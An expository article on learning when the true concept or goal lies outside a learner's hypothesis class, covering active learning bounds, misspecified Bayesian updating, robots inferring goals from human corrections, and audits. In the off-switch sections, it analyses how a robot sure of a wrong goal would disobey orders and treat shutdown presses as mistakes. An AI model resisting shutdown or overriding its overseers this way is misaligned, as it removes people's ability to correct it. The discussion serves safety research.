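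A small θ makes CAL fast because the region can then halve repeatedly. Suppose the region holds a share Δ of the inputs, and the learner labels enough random inputs from it that every survivor is wrong on at most 1/(2θ) of the region. Each survivor then differs from the truth on at most Δ/(2θ) of all inputs. By the definition of θ, the survivors can disagree on at most θ times that share, which is Δ/2. Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David (2026), in *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, use a version of this argument for a learner that gets responses only for some of the positive inputs. For ordinary labels, each halving takes roughly dθ labels, where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of a class's complexity that equals 1 for thresholds. About log₂(1/ε) halvings are enough, so the total number of labels grows with the logarithm of 1/ε. Both the halving argument and this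 label count assume realizability, since the truth has to stay among the survivors.

### The price in labels of a wrong class

Let ν be the error rate of the best hypothesis in the class, and let ε be how much worse than that the learner may be. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues quote a bound that Hanneke published in 2014, in which the number of labels is of the order of

θ · (ν²/ε² + log(1/ε)) · (d log θ + log(log(1/ε)/δ)),

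where δ is the permitted chance of failure. In the realizable case ν is 0 and only the logarithm is left in the first bracket. Otherwise ν²/ε² soon takes over.

The region of disagreement explains this term. Two rules that are each wrong on 5 per cent of inputs can differ on as many as 10 per cent, so the learner can't shrink the region much below ν while such rules remain candidates. At that point the best hypothesis may be making most of its mistakes inside the region. A difference of ε between two rules' overall error rates becomes a difference of about ε/ν inside it, and detecting that takes about (ν/ε)² labels. Labelling random inputs would take about ν/ε², so choosing the questions reduces the number of labels by a factor of roughly 1/ν, which is large only when the best hypothesis is nearly right.

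The table shows this for ε = 1 per cent, leaving out constants and the complexity of the class. The second column is ν²/ε² + ln(1/ε) and the third is ν/ε² + 1/ε.

| Best error rate in the class | Chosen labels | Random labels | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 100 | 22-fold |
| 5% | 30 | 600 | 20-fold |
| 12.5% (the threshold example) | 161 | 1,350 | 8-fold |
| 25% | 630 | 2,600 | 4-fold |

Kääriäinen proved that no active learner can avoid the ν²/ε² term in general. Balcan and colleagues show that, for thresholds, A² matches this term up to logarithmic factors when ν is larger than ε, and keeps the exponential saving of binary search when ν is below ε/16. The second guarantee covers getting within 1 percentage point of the best threshold only if that threshold is wrong on fewer than one input in 1,600. For linear boundaries through the centre of a sphere in d dimensions, with inputs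 spread evenly over its surface, the condition is ν < ε/(16√d). With 100 features, this limit on ν is ten times lower than the limit for thresholds. With reasonable bounds, A² never needs many more labels than a learner that picks inputs at random.

A learner that keeps refining its rule as inputs arrive may have to keep requesting labels. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) bounds the number of labels such an algorithm requests over n inputs. The main term of the bound is proportional to ν · n, where ν is the error rate of the best candidate rule, and this term is unavoidable in the worst case. If the best rule is wrong on an eighth of a million inputs, the learner may need around 125,000 labels.

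In the older bounds, θ also multiplied the ν² term, which could cancel all the savings once θ approached 1/ν. Hanneke (2025) removed this factor in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*. He proves that, for every hypothesis class, the leading term of the optimal label count is smaller than the one for random labels by a factor proportional to ν. This settles a question that had been open for most of the field's history, and it means that choosing questions still helps when the class is wrong. But the learner gets no closer to the intended concept than the best hypothesis in the class.

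Soltani Moakhar and colleagues require an error rate of at most (1 + ε) times the best, because an allowance of 1 percentage point is generous if the best tree is wrong on one input in a thousand. Their algorithm tracks how fast the region shrinks instead of first estimating the best error rate, which would take a number of labels proportional to 1/ν. If the region stays large after many labels, the best hypothesis must have a substantial error rate, and the algorithm uses that lower bound to decide when to stop. A learner could also treat slow shrinkage as a sign that its class may be wrong, though noisy labels would cause it too.

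Abstaining can restore the exponential savings. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, lets the finished rule decline some inputs and counts each refusal as slightly less than the half an error expected from a random guess. The learner then has no reason to use labels on inputs where the answers look random. Zhu's algorithm achieves exponential savings without assuming low noise, and he extends the approach to neural networks. He treats misspecified classes in an extension of the main analysis. This kind of abstaining doesn't obviously help on 15 and 16, where the labels are consistent and the learner is certain of its wrong answer.

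In practice, the gains from choosing questions have been modest. Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, measured an improvement of 1 to 4 per cent over labelling random examples when labels were scarce. Training on altered copies of labelled examples, or on unlabelled examples as well, gave improvements of up to 60 per cent. Active learning still helped when combined with those methods. The active learning figures combine the benefit of informative questions with any harm from a skewed sample, so they don't show how large the bias is.

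### Nearly the best rule, for one source of inputs

Under an agnostic guarantee, the learner's average error rate will, with high probability, be within ε of that of the best hypothesis in the class, on inputs from the same source as the ones it learned from. The guarantee can hold even when the learner has entirely the wrong concept. If 95 per cent of photographs follow the pattern in which Soviet tanks appear in sunshine and American tanks under cloud, a rule that uses only brightness is wrong on 5 per cent of them, and an agnostic learner limited to brightness meets the guarantee by finding that rule. An average also counts all mistakes equally. Taylor and colleagues wanted a system that makes no significant mistakes, but a system with a very low average error rate could still give one disastrous answer in every ten thousand.

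The guarantee also depends on the mix of inputs staying the same, because "best in the class" means best for that mix. When all sixteen inputs are equally common, a learner can correctly choose "x is at least 4", which has an error rate of 12.5 per cent, over the rule that accepts nothing, which is wrong on 11 of 16. If only 14, 15 and 16 turn up, equally often, the first rule is wrong two times in three and the second only one time in three. If only 15 and 16 turn up, the first rule is always wrong and the second always right.

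Under realizability, the intended concept has an error rate of zero on every mix of inputs, so it remains the best hypothesis after any shift. A learner that has found it exactly will make no errors on new inputs, while one that has only come within ε of it on the old inputs could still do badly on new ones, though further labels would lead it to the right concept. None of a misspecified learner's hypotheses is correct, so it may have to replace the one it had settled on after each shift.

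Agnostic guarantees also weaken when the learner gets its feedback indirectly. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study a training method in which two AI models argue over an answer and a person judges the argument, so the models see the verdict but never the true answer. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after every prediction, k wrong labels add about k mistakes plus a smaller term. With debate, for some problems, the best deterministic learner makes at most d mistakes if the judge is always right, but at least on the order of d · k if the judge errs in k rounds. With d = 20 and k = 50, that is on the order of 1,000 mistakes.

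## Learning a person's goals when the goal is not among the candidates

The learners described so far get labels from a person. A system inferring what a person wants usually gets messier evidence, such as what the person does, what they order, and how they react when the system gets something wrong. People act inconsistently, so a single observation rarely rules out a goal. Bayesian updating suits this kind of evidence. The learner gives each hypothesis a starting weight, called its prior, and multiplies it by the probability of each new observation under that hypothesis. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The results, called the posterior, are its new degrees of belief. The rule only moves belief around within the class, so if every hypothesis is false, belief still ends up on one or more of them.

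### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 30 per cent or 60 per cent of the time, and starts with even odds. Heads is twice as probable under 0.6 as under 0.3, so each head doubles the odds in favour of 0.6. Tails has a probability of 0.4 under the 0.6 hypothesis and 0.7 under the 0.3 hypothesis, so each tail multiplies those odds by 4/7. A head and a tail together multiply them by 8/7. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the odds are (8/7)^50, or about 800 to 1, in favour of 0.6.

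The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a hypothesis Q is from the truth P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x. It is the average evidence for the truth over the hypothesis that each observation supplies, in units called nats. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The hypothesis 0.3 is 0.087 nats from a fair coin and 0.6 is 0.020 nats from it, so each toss supplies about 0.067 nats in favour of 0.6. A hundred tosses supply 6.7 nats, which gives the same odds of 800 to 1.

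Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when the model is wrong, belief under certain conditions eventually settles within a set of hypotheses that depends on the hypothesis class, the prior and the true source of the data. The survey *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Berk with noticing that this set consists of the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. For many well-behaved problems, it contains a single hypothesis. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves a similar result for much larger classes.

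After 100 tosses, the coin learner gives a probability of 99.9 per cent to 0.6, which is false. It began undecided and became nearly certain of a wrong answer, so falling uncertainty does not show that the favoured hypothesis is right. A learner that asked for help only when it was uncertain would have stopped asking. Checking the tosses against what 0.6 predicts could reveal the problem, but Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another.

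The odds of 800 to 1 are for a typical run. In about one run in seven, a fair coin gives 44 heads or fewer in 100 tosses, and the learner then favours 0.3. After 1,000 tosses the learner almost never favours 0.3, and the typical odds for 0.6 are about 10^29 to 1.

The hypothesis nearest to the truth in KL divergence may not be the nearest for the learner's purposes. Suppose a machine part fails 10 per cent of the time and the learner's two hypotheses are 0.1 per cent and 30 per cent. The lower figure is numerically closer, but it makes each failure very unlikely, which KL divergence penalises heavily. The divergence is 0.37 nats for 0.1 per cent and 0.12 nats for 30 per cent, so the learner's belief moves to 30 per cent. That might be the safer mistake for someone deciding whether to inspect the part, but an expensive one for someone deciding whether to scrap it.

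Two hypotheses can also be equally near the truth. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) use the example of a fair coin when the only hypotheses are that the probability of heads is 0.2 or 0.8. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. Starting from even odds, 55 heads and 45 tails give odds of 4^10, or about a million to one, in favour of 0.8. In more than a third of runs of 100 tosses, a fair coin lands at least that far from an even split. So the learner often becomes almost certain of one of two equally bad hypotheses, and which one depends on chance. If the tails later catch up, the odds return to even and may then favour 0.2 just as strongly. Berk's paper also contains an example in which belief never settles on one of the nearest hypotheses.

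A learner need not take longer to reach its best available hypothesis when the truth is missing from its class. *Misspecified Universal Learning* (Vituri and Feder, 2026) studies a learner that predicts data from a source outside its class, and measures how much worse it predicts, in the worst case, than the best hypothesis in the class. This shortfall is about the same as when the class contains the source, so it depends mainly on the size of the class and not on the range of possible sources. The measure leaves out the gap between the best hypothesis and the truth, which for the coin learner stays at 0.020 nats per toss.

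### When belief misses even the nearest hypothesis

Berk's result has conditions. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows through examples that belief may not gather around the nearest hypothesis without assumptions beyond the usual ones. Grünwald and van Ommen found a failure in linear regression, one of the most common models in statistics, which predicts a number y as a weighted sum of other numbers plus random noise.

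In their simplest experiment, about half the data points lie exactly at (0, 0). For the other half, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is pure noise around zero. The learner considers curves with up to 50 terms. The best of these is the flat line y = 0, which correctly describes how y depends on x on average. The true distribution is missing from the candidates only because every hypothesis assumes that the noise is equally large everywhere. With 100 data points, Bayesian updating still favours wiggly curves over the flat line and predicts badly.

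In the main experiments, the prediction depends on four variables, and the learner can use up to 50. Over the first 100 data points, its average squared error is about three times that of the best hypothesis. The learner eventually recovers, but much later if it can use up to 100 variables. When its assumption about noise is correct, the extra variables do no harm. So adding hypotheses to a class that still lacks the true one can make learning worse.

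Grünwald and van Ommen trace the problem to how a Bayesian learner predicts. The learner averages the predictions of its hypotheses, weighted by its belief in each, and the average can fit the data better than any single hypothesis. In the simplest experiment, the wiggly curves probably agree near (0, 0) and differ elsewhere, so their average approximates the uneven noise that no single hypothesis allows. Updating then keeps belief spread over a group of hypotheses that are each worse than the flat line.

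Their repair is to learn more slowly. They raise the probability that each hypothesis gave to the data to a power η, the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior. With η = 1 this is ordinary updating, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. Their algorithm, SafeBayes, tries a range of values for η. For each value, it goes through the data in order and, before each new point, calculates the average error that hypotheses drawn at random from the current posterior would make if each predicted that point alone. It then picks the η with the lowest total error. Scoring hypotheses singly keeps SafeBayes from favoring an η just because the average of many hypotheses predicts well. In the simplest experiment SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4, and it predicted well both there and when the model was correct.

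They call their own test data "evilly chosen" and say that whether real data cause similar trouble needs further study. They demonstrate the failure by experiment but do not prove it, although Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved a related failure for a more artificial problem. The repair can at best lead the learner to the nearest hypothesis. With η = 0.4, the learner choosing between 0.3 and 0.6 reaches odds of only 14 to 1 after 100 tosses, but by 500 tosses the odds have passed 600,000 to 1, still in favour of a false value.

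### Pushes that a robot can't explain

Working out a person's goal from their behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. The hypotheses are goals, and researchers often write a goal as a weighted sum of features. For a robot arm carrying a cup, the features might be the cup's distance from the table, its distance from a laptop, and how fast the arm moves. The weights determine how much each feature adds to the cost of a movement. To connect goals with behaviour, researchers commonly assume that the person is "noisily rational", which means that the probability of an action falls exponentially with its cost:

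P(action) ∝ e^(−β · cost).

The number β describes how reliably the person chooses low-cost actions. If β is 0 they act at random, and if it is very large they almost always choose the best action.

Suppose a woman pushes a robot arm carrying coffee away from her body because she doesn't want the coffee spilled on her. The robot has no feature for distance from people. Her push also changes the cup's height, so the robot infers that she wants the cup closer to the table and moves it there. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) built a robot that tries to avoid this mistake. They point out that keeping track of uncertainty doesn't help, because the learner still assumes that one of its hypotheses is correct.

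Their solution is to estimate β from each push instead of fixing it in advance. A person who cares about a feature the robot knows should change it efficiently. The robot therefore calculates the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares this with the real one:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where u is the real push, u* is the smallest sufficient push, and k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. Suppose someone pushes with a strength of 3 downwards and 4 sideways, and the robot knows only about the table. A push of 3 straight down would have lowered the cup just as much, so the difference between the squares is 25 − 9 = 16. If the push had been 3 downwards and 0.5 sideways, the difference would have been only 0.25, and β̂ would have been 64 times larger. A low β̂ suggests that the person was trying to do something else.

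The robot then turns β̂ into a probability that the push was about a feature it knows, and scales its learning by that probability, so it changes its weights as much as an ordinary learner would when the probability is 1 and not at all when it is 0.

To calibrate this step, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push a seven-jointed robot arm once while it carried a cup. Each person tried to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from their body, or its angle. They then calculated what β̂ would have been for robots that knew different subsets of these features. It was close to zero when the robot lacked the feature the person was correcting, and significantly higher when the robot had it (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still noticeably changed the features the robot did know, so an ordinary learner would have drawn wrong conclusions from them.

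Next, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people correct a robot while it was learning. In two tasks the robot carried a cup too high above the table, and in two others it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot's model included the relevant feature in only one task of each pair. Everyone tried both the ordinary learner and the new one without knowing how either worked. Regret was the difference in features between the robot's movement and the one the person had been told to teach it. The new method had significantly lower regret when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), and the two methods did about equally well when it was included (p = 0.9991).

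The participants also reported less unwanted learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, since the new method keeps the robot from learning a wrong goal but doesn't teach it the right one. The study had only twelve participants, ten of them with technical backgrounds. The calibration also used pushes that the researchers had already sorted into explainable and unexplainable, which they could do only because they had decided which features the robot lacked. Designers couldn't sort pushes this way for a goal they hadn't thought of.

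### When a known goal explains the wrong behaviour

The robot can detect a missing goal only if none of its known goals explains the behaviour well. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, using complete demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole movement. The robot represented goals with three features: efficiency, distance from the table, and distance from a laptop. It updated its belief jointly over 19 ways of weighting these features and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. Twelve people moved a cup from a shelf to a table with a particular aim in mind.

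| What people tried to do | Could the robot represent it? | Belief after one demonstration | Belief after all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | Usually high confidence in the right goal | Right goal, lower confidence |
| Keep away from their own body | No | Low confidence in every goal | Low confidence in every goal |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | Sometimes high confidence in "avoid the laptop" | Low confidence, with "avoid the laptop" slightly ahead |
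| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear favourite | Right goal, fairly high confidence |

The third row is the most worrying. From the new starting position, some of the movements that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop. The robot could explain these movements well with a goal it already had, so it became confident in that goal, which was wrong. Other people took a route near the laptop, which made this explanation doubtful. If everyone had taken the first route, the data would not have revealed the missing goal. The tank story has the same problem, because the weather matched the type of tank in every photograph.

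In the last row, the robot has the right feature, but the researchers defined it in a way that didn't match how people naturally move. The feature adds up the distance from the table over the entire movement, so the best movement lowers the cup to table height immediately and then slides it along. Most people lowered it gradually. The robot therefore treated them as careless demonstrators and needed all 12 demonstrations to identify their goal.

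Bobu and colleagues call the problem in the third row perhaps the biggest limitation of their work, and expect it to grow with the size of the hypothesis class. In a rich class, some wrong hypothesis can nearly always explain a single demonstration, so the robot needs many varied demonstrations before every wrong hypothesis fails to explain at least some of them. Adding hypotheses can bring the intended concept into the class, but it also makes a missing concept harder to notice.

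They suggest that a robot with low confidence in every goal could stop and ask the person what they meant, ignore the input and carry on with its task, or switch to a larger hypothesis class, which would need more data and computation. Asking is closest to what the version-space learner does when its hypotheses disagree, but here the robot would ask because all the hypotheses explain the person badly, even if they agree with one another.

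### Mistakes about the person

A low β̂ can also mean that the robot has the wrong model of how people act. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a wrong model from a missing goal. Even when the person's goal is among the candidates, a wrong model of the person can lead the robot to infer the wrong goal.

A robot can infer the wrong goal even when the right one is among its hypotheses, if it is wrong about the person's options. Suppose a woman wants to get to her office quickly and hates the stairs, but climbs them every day because the lift is broken. A robot watching her has two hypotheses: she wants exercise, or she wants to get there quickly. It assumes that the lift works, that someone who wants exercise takes the stairs 90 per cent of the time, and that someone in a hurry takes them 10 per cent of the time. Each climb therefore multiplies its odds for exercise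 by nine. If it starts at even odds, after five days they are about 59,000 to 1 in favour of exercise.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied robots that are wrong about which options a person is choosing from. They found that some of these errors do no harm on average, while others, such as the one in the stairs example, can lead a robot to believe the opposite of what it should.

Skalse and Abate worked out mathematically which errors in the model of the person still let a learner recover the person's reward function, meaning their goal written as a number to maximise. A wrong value of β is one of the harmless errors for the noisily rational model. Behaviour under this model depends only on β multiplied by the cost, so if the true β is 2 and the robot assumes 1, it infers weights twice as large as the real ones. Doubling every weight doesn't change which action is best. Because only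 the product matters, Bobu and colleagues fix the overall size of the weights when they estimate β and the weights together, so that different values of β are comparable.

A wrong assumption about how much people care about the future is more serious. Suppose a man chooses one biscuit today over two tomorrow because he is impatient. A robot that assumes he is perfectly patient concludes that he likes one biscuit better than two. If it later chooses for him when both options are available immediately, it will pick the single biscuit. More data of the same kind would make it more confident in this conclusion.

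### Orders that no hypothesis can explain

The same problem affects whether a robot obeys orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that gets an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. The robot uses the orders as evidence about the person's goal and takes the action that is best under its current estimate of that goal. If its model is right, a robot that does this with full Bayesian updating never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and it does better if the person sometimes gives bad orders. A self-driving car, for example, shouldn't let a child turn on manual mode by accident.

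This advantage depends on the hypothesis class. Milli and colleagues prove that such a robot follows an order only if some hypothesis in its class makes the ordered action the best choice. Their example has three actions with the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). These could be turning the heating down, leaving it alone and turning it up, with warmth and energy use as the two features. Turning it up is best if the weights add up to a positive number, and turning it down is best if they add up to a negative number, so leaving it alone is never strictly better than both. If a man who likes the room as it is keeps ordering the robot to leave the heating alone, it will treat each order as a mistake, because his goal of staying near the present temperature isn't a weighted sum of the two features.

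Milli and colleagues found that, in general, a robot that lacks some of the features the person cares about is less obedient than it should be, while one with extra, irrelevant features is more obedient. The robot with extra features still does better than one that always obeys, but the robot with missing features may do worse. A robot that disagrees with an order can conclude either that the person made a mistake or that its own estimate of the goal is wrong. With more features, the robot has more candidate goals under which the order makes sense, so it is probably slower to conclude that the person made a mistake.

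Milli and colleagues also use disobedience as a warning sign. A robot that estimates the goal by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make the orders so far most probable, should follow nearly every first order, because a single order is easy to fit. If its estimate favors refusing a first order, its hypothesis class is probably missing a feature, and Milli and colleagues have it obey. The robot arm, by contrast, may discard a push it can't explain. That is probably harmless when the push is on a coffee cup, but ignoring a confusing order to stop could be a disaster.

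### Why uncertainty stops protecting the off switch

Some researchers hoped that uncertainty about goals would make a system accept being switched off, an argument Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed in 2017. Suppose a robot estimates that an action has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to a person and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot first lets the person switch it off, and the person knows which case holds, the robot acts only in the good case, and the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. So a robot whose goal is to give the person what they want has a reason to keep the switch working.

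Ryan Carey (2018) argued that this reason can disappear if the true goal lies outside the set of goals the robot can represent. Suppose the action is really worth −20 because of something that none of the robot's hypotheses includes. The robot gives 50% probability to a goal under which the action is worth 10 and 50% to one under which it is worth 2, so it expects 6 from acting. It also believes that people press the off switch by mistake one time in ten. It therefore expects only 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 from waiting for permission, which makes acting look better.

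Now the person presses the switch. Under both goals the press must be a mistake, so both give it a probability of one in ten. The press therefore changes neither the odds between them nor the expected value of 6. If the robot thought that mistakes were more common when less was at stake, the press would move some belief to the goal with a value of 2, which is still better than 0. However many times the person presses the switch, the robot will expect stopping to be worse, because it is worse under every goal in the robot's class.

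Adding even an unlikely hypothesis that the action is harmful changes this. For example, the robot might give 1 per cent of its prior to a goal that values the action at −20, under which the person would press the switch 90 per cent of the time. One press raises the probability of that goal to about 8 per cent, and the robot still expects to gain by continuing. If it treats a second press as independent evidence, the probability rises to 45 per cent, the expected value falls to −5.7, and the robot stops. This fits Milli and colleagues' finding that extra features make a robot more obedient. But someone has to have put the relevant hypothesis in the class. Priors that cover every computable hypothesis are meant to include it automatically, but they have drawbacks of their own.

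Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, raised a related objection that he calls the problem of fully updated deference. Uncertainty gives a system a reason to defer to people only while it can still learn from their reactions. Once it has learned everything it can from them, that reason is gone, and it will act on its final estimate of what they want even if they object. In the model that Milli and colleagues use, the robot likewise obeys less as it learns the goal, until it follows only the orders that are actually best.

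If the person's goal is in the class and the system's model of the person is right, the system can learn the goal correctly. Its refusals to be switched off will then be in the person's interest, and there is no need to switch it off. If either condition fails, the fully updated system is like the coin learner, nearly certain of the nearest false hypothesis, and it has stopped treating the person's objections as evidence. The argument from uncertainty therefore gives no protection to people whose goal the system can't represent, and they are the ones who most need the off switch.

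Another reply is to keep the system from ever becoming certain, either by including more hypotheses than seem necessary or by using a learning rate below 1. Both would delay the loss of deference, but a slower learner still loses it eventually, and a larger class helps only if it includes a goal under which the person's objection makes sense. The detection methods of Bobu, Milli and their colleagues go further, because they let a robot react to evidence that all its candidate goals are wrong. But a robot that is confident for the wrong reason, like the one that mistook "keep away from me" for "keep away from the laptop", would not detect the error.

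Carey prefers to make shutdown depend on weaker assumptions. A system might stop when told to as long as one small, carefully checked component works, even if its prior or its set of goals is wrong. Shutdown would then not require realizability, which matters because an error there may be impossible to correct. But this gives up part of the benefit that Milli and colleagues describe, since a system that always obeys the off switch will also obey when someone presses it by mistake. Stopping can itself be dangerous, as it is for a car on a motorway, so the designers would still have to decide what counts as a safe shutdown.

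## Noticing that every candidate is wrong

A learner that asks for labels only where its candidates disagree can't discover an error they all share, as happened with the threshold learner on 15 and 16. Bobu and colleagues' robot arms could sometimes notice that the person's goal was missing from their candidates, because people pushed and guided the arms whether or not the candidate goals agreed. A learner that has to request its evidence can get the same protection only by sometimes requesting labels where its candidates agree.

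### Random audits

The simplest method is to pick some of those inputs at random and have a person label them. If 1 per cent of the agreed answers are wrong, the probability that 299 independent checks all miss the errors is 0.99^299, or just under 5 per cent, so the checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. For the same chance at other error rates, the number of checks needed is about 3 divided by the rate. The threshold learner is wrong on two inputs out of sixteen, so 23 checks would be enough if all sixteen were equally common.

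Müller, Luo and Barber (2025) point out in *Are all models wrong?* that an audit using labels that played no part in choosing a rule gives an unbiased estimate of the rule's error rate, even if the concept the person meant is missing from the hypothesis class. The rule has to stay fixed during the audit, so a learner that revises its rule has to start the audit again.

Audits work poorly when errors are rare and disastrous. An error rate of one in ten thousand takes about 30,000 checks to detect, and one in a million takes about 3 million. If a person checks 1 per cent of a learner's agreed answers, each error has a 1 in 100 chance of being caught, so on average the learner makes 99 errors before the person catches one, however often errors occur. That may be acceptable for misfiled messages, but not when a single error is a catastrophe. A designer could have people check high-stakes actions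 more often, but this requires a reliable way to recognise such actions, and the learner's concept of harm may be the one that is wrong.

An audit also samples only inputs that occur while it runs, so the threshold learner would pass any audit in which no number above 14 came up. If auditing continued after larger numbers appeared, it would eventually find the errors, but the learner would already have made some.

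When a person's label contradicts the learner, the label may be wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examines three AI models' answers to 1,500 multiple-choice questions. On 134 questions (8.9 per cent), every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, and it was not the official one. Other researchers had reported a similar rate of labelling errors for the same test. But the models also share mistakes. When two of them were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64 to 74 per cent of the time, compared with 26 to 27 per cent when the researchers shuffled the questions. Someone would have to check each of the 134 questions to find out whether the models or the official answer was wrong.

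### Second opinions from other models

Checking the learner's answers takes people a lot of time, so a designer might compare them with another model's answers instead. If the other model has a different hypothesis class, the comparison can reveal an error that all the learner's candidates share, unless the other model makes the same error.

In the preprint *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) measured how often panels of language models from different developers all gave the same wrong answer. This never happened on 60 mathematics competition problems, but it happened on 3 per cent of a set of graduate-level science questions and on 14 per cent of a broad, ten-option knowledge test. Liu calls this rate the shared-error floor, because no measure of agreement can detect these errors.

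The floor depends heavily on whether the models tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose four models each get 20 per cent of questions wrong, and a model that is wrong has a 50 per cent chance of giving one particular wrong answer. If they fail independently, all four give that answer on 0.2⁴ × 0.5⁴ of the questions, or 1 in 10,000. If the correlation between their failures is 0.5, Liu's formula gives 44 in 10,000.

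*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the errors of more accurate models are more strongly correlated. In one comparison, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. As models improve, they make fewer errors, but a second model may become less likely to catch the ones that remain.

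### When the search for information avoids the error

In the preprint *Learning to Outgrow a Theory*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) study learners that choose their own experiments to discover how a system works. They address the case where every candidate leaves out the same mechanism, which they call shared structural misspecification.

Their smallest example has two experiments. According to the learner's class, the first gives results around an unknown number θ and the second gives results around 0, both with normally distributed noise of variance σ². In reality, the second gives results around some other number Δ. This would happen if the learner weighed a jar on a kitchen scale, assuming the empty scale read zero when it actually read 5 grams.

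A common strategy is to run whichever experiment should reveal the most about θ. If the learner's remaining uncertainty about θ has variance v, the expected information from weighing the jar once more is

½ ln(1 + v/σ²).

If v starts out equal to σ², the expected information from weighing the jar is 0.35 nats the first time and about 0.0005 nats after a thousand weighings, but it never reaches zero. The expected information from reading the empty scale is exactly zero, because that reading is unrelated to the jar under every hypothesis in the class. So the learner keeps weighing the jar, growing more certain of a weight that is 5 grams too high, and never checks the empty scale.

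Ma and colleagues choose experiments differently. Their method proposes a change to the class, such as an extra term in an equation, and predicts what each experiment would show if the change were right. It then calculates how well the present class could explain those results:

J = min over θ of Σ w(e) · D(q(·|e) ‖ P_θ(·|e)),

where w(e) is the share of runs that go to experiment e, q is the prediction of the changed class, P_θ is that of the present class, and D is the KL divergence. A large J means that no value of θ could explain the whole set of results. The method also reserves some weight for covering the full range of permitted experiments, which serves a similar purpose to an audit.

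Because one θ has to fit all the data, two experiments together can reveal an error that neither reveals alone. Suppose that two scales agree under every hypothesis in the class, but their readings actually differ by two standard deviations of the noise. If a share w of the weighings uses the first scale, J is 2w(1 − w). J is 0 when all the weighings use one scale, since the learner can adjust the jar's weight to fit, and 0.5 nats per weighing when half use each. When Ma and colleagues let each experiment have its own θ in the calculation, the method found the right mechanism in 70.5 per cent of their main tests, down from 89.5 per cent.

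### Rejecting a whole class

J only guides the choice of experiments. To reject a class, Ma and colleagues use the actual results. Before each experiment the learner commits to a rival prediction q, and after n results it computes

E = q(Y₁) · … · q(Yₙ) / max over θ of [p_θ(Y₁) · … · p_θ(Yₙ)],

which compares how probable the rival made the results with how probable the best member of the class made them. The learner rejects the class if E ever reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted chance of a false alarm.

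The false-alarm guarantee follows from Ville's inequality. If some member θ* of the class is true, the ratio of q to p_θ* behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets. By this inequality, the chance that such a gambler ever has £40 is at most 1 in 40. The denominator of E uses the best-fitting θ, which fits at least as well as θ*, so E never exceeds the gambler's money. The guarantee therefore holds however often the learner looks at the results, even if it uses them to choose its next experiment.

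A learner that moves from one class to another could raise a false alarm each time. Ma and colleagues therefore allow a false-alarm probability of α/(j(j + 1)) for the j-th class. With α at 5 per cent, the thresholds for the first three classes are 40, 120 and 240, and the chance of ever rejecting a correct class is at most 5 per cent.

The learner that assumed a fair coin must land heads either 30 or 60 per cent of the time shows how the test differs from Bayesian updating. After 50 heads and 50 tails, Bayesian updating had made it 99.9 per cent sure that the rate was 60 per cent. When the alternative is a fair coin, E is about 8 at that point, which is suspicious but too low for the learner to reject either hypothesis. After about 180 evenly split tosses, E passes 40 and the learner rejects both.

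The test needs a suitable rival. If the rival predicts 90 per cent heads, each pair of one head and one tail multiplies E by 0.09/0.24, so E shrinks towards zero and the test fails to reject the false class. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes that a badly chosen alternative can leave a test with no power. One solution is a rival that learns from the data. Weihan Li and colleagues, whose sixteen-number environment was the model for the threshold learner, use one that keeps a smoothed count of the labels seen at each input.

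They also show that, in the long run, each label adds evidence equal on average to the KL divergence between the truth and the best rule in the class, weighted by how often each input comes up. In their environment, 8 per cent of labels are randomly wrong. If the intended concept is "4 to 14" and all sixteen numbers are equally common, each label adds about 0.26 nats of evidence against thresholds. If 15 and 16 together make up one input in a thousand, each label adds about 0.002 nats, so reaching the 3 nats needed for 95 per cent confidence takes at least 1,500 labels. If 15 and 16 never come up, the evidence never grows, so the test has the same weakness as a random audit.

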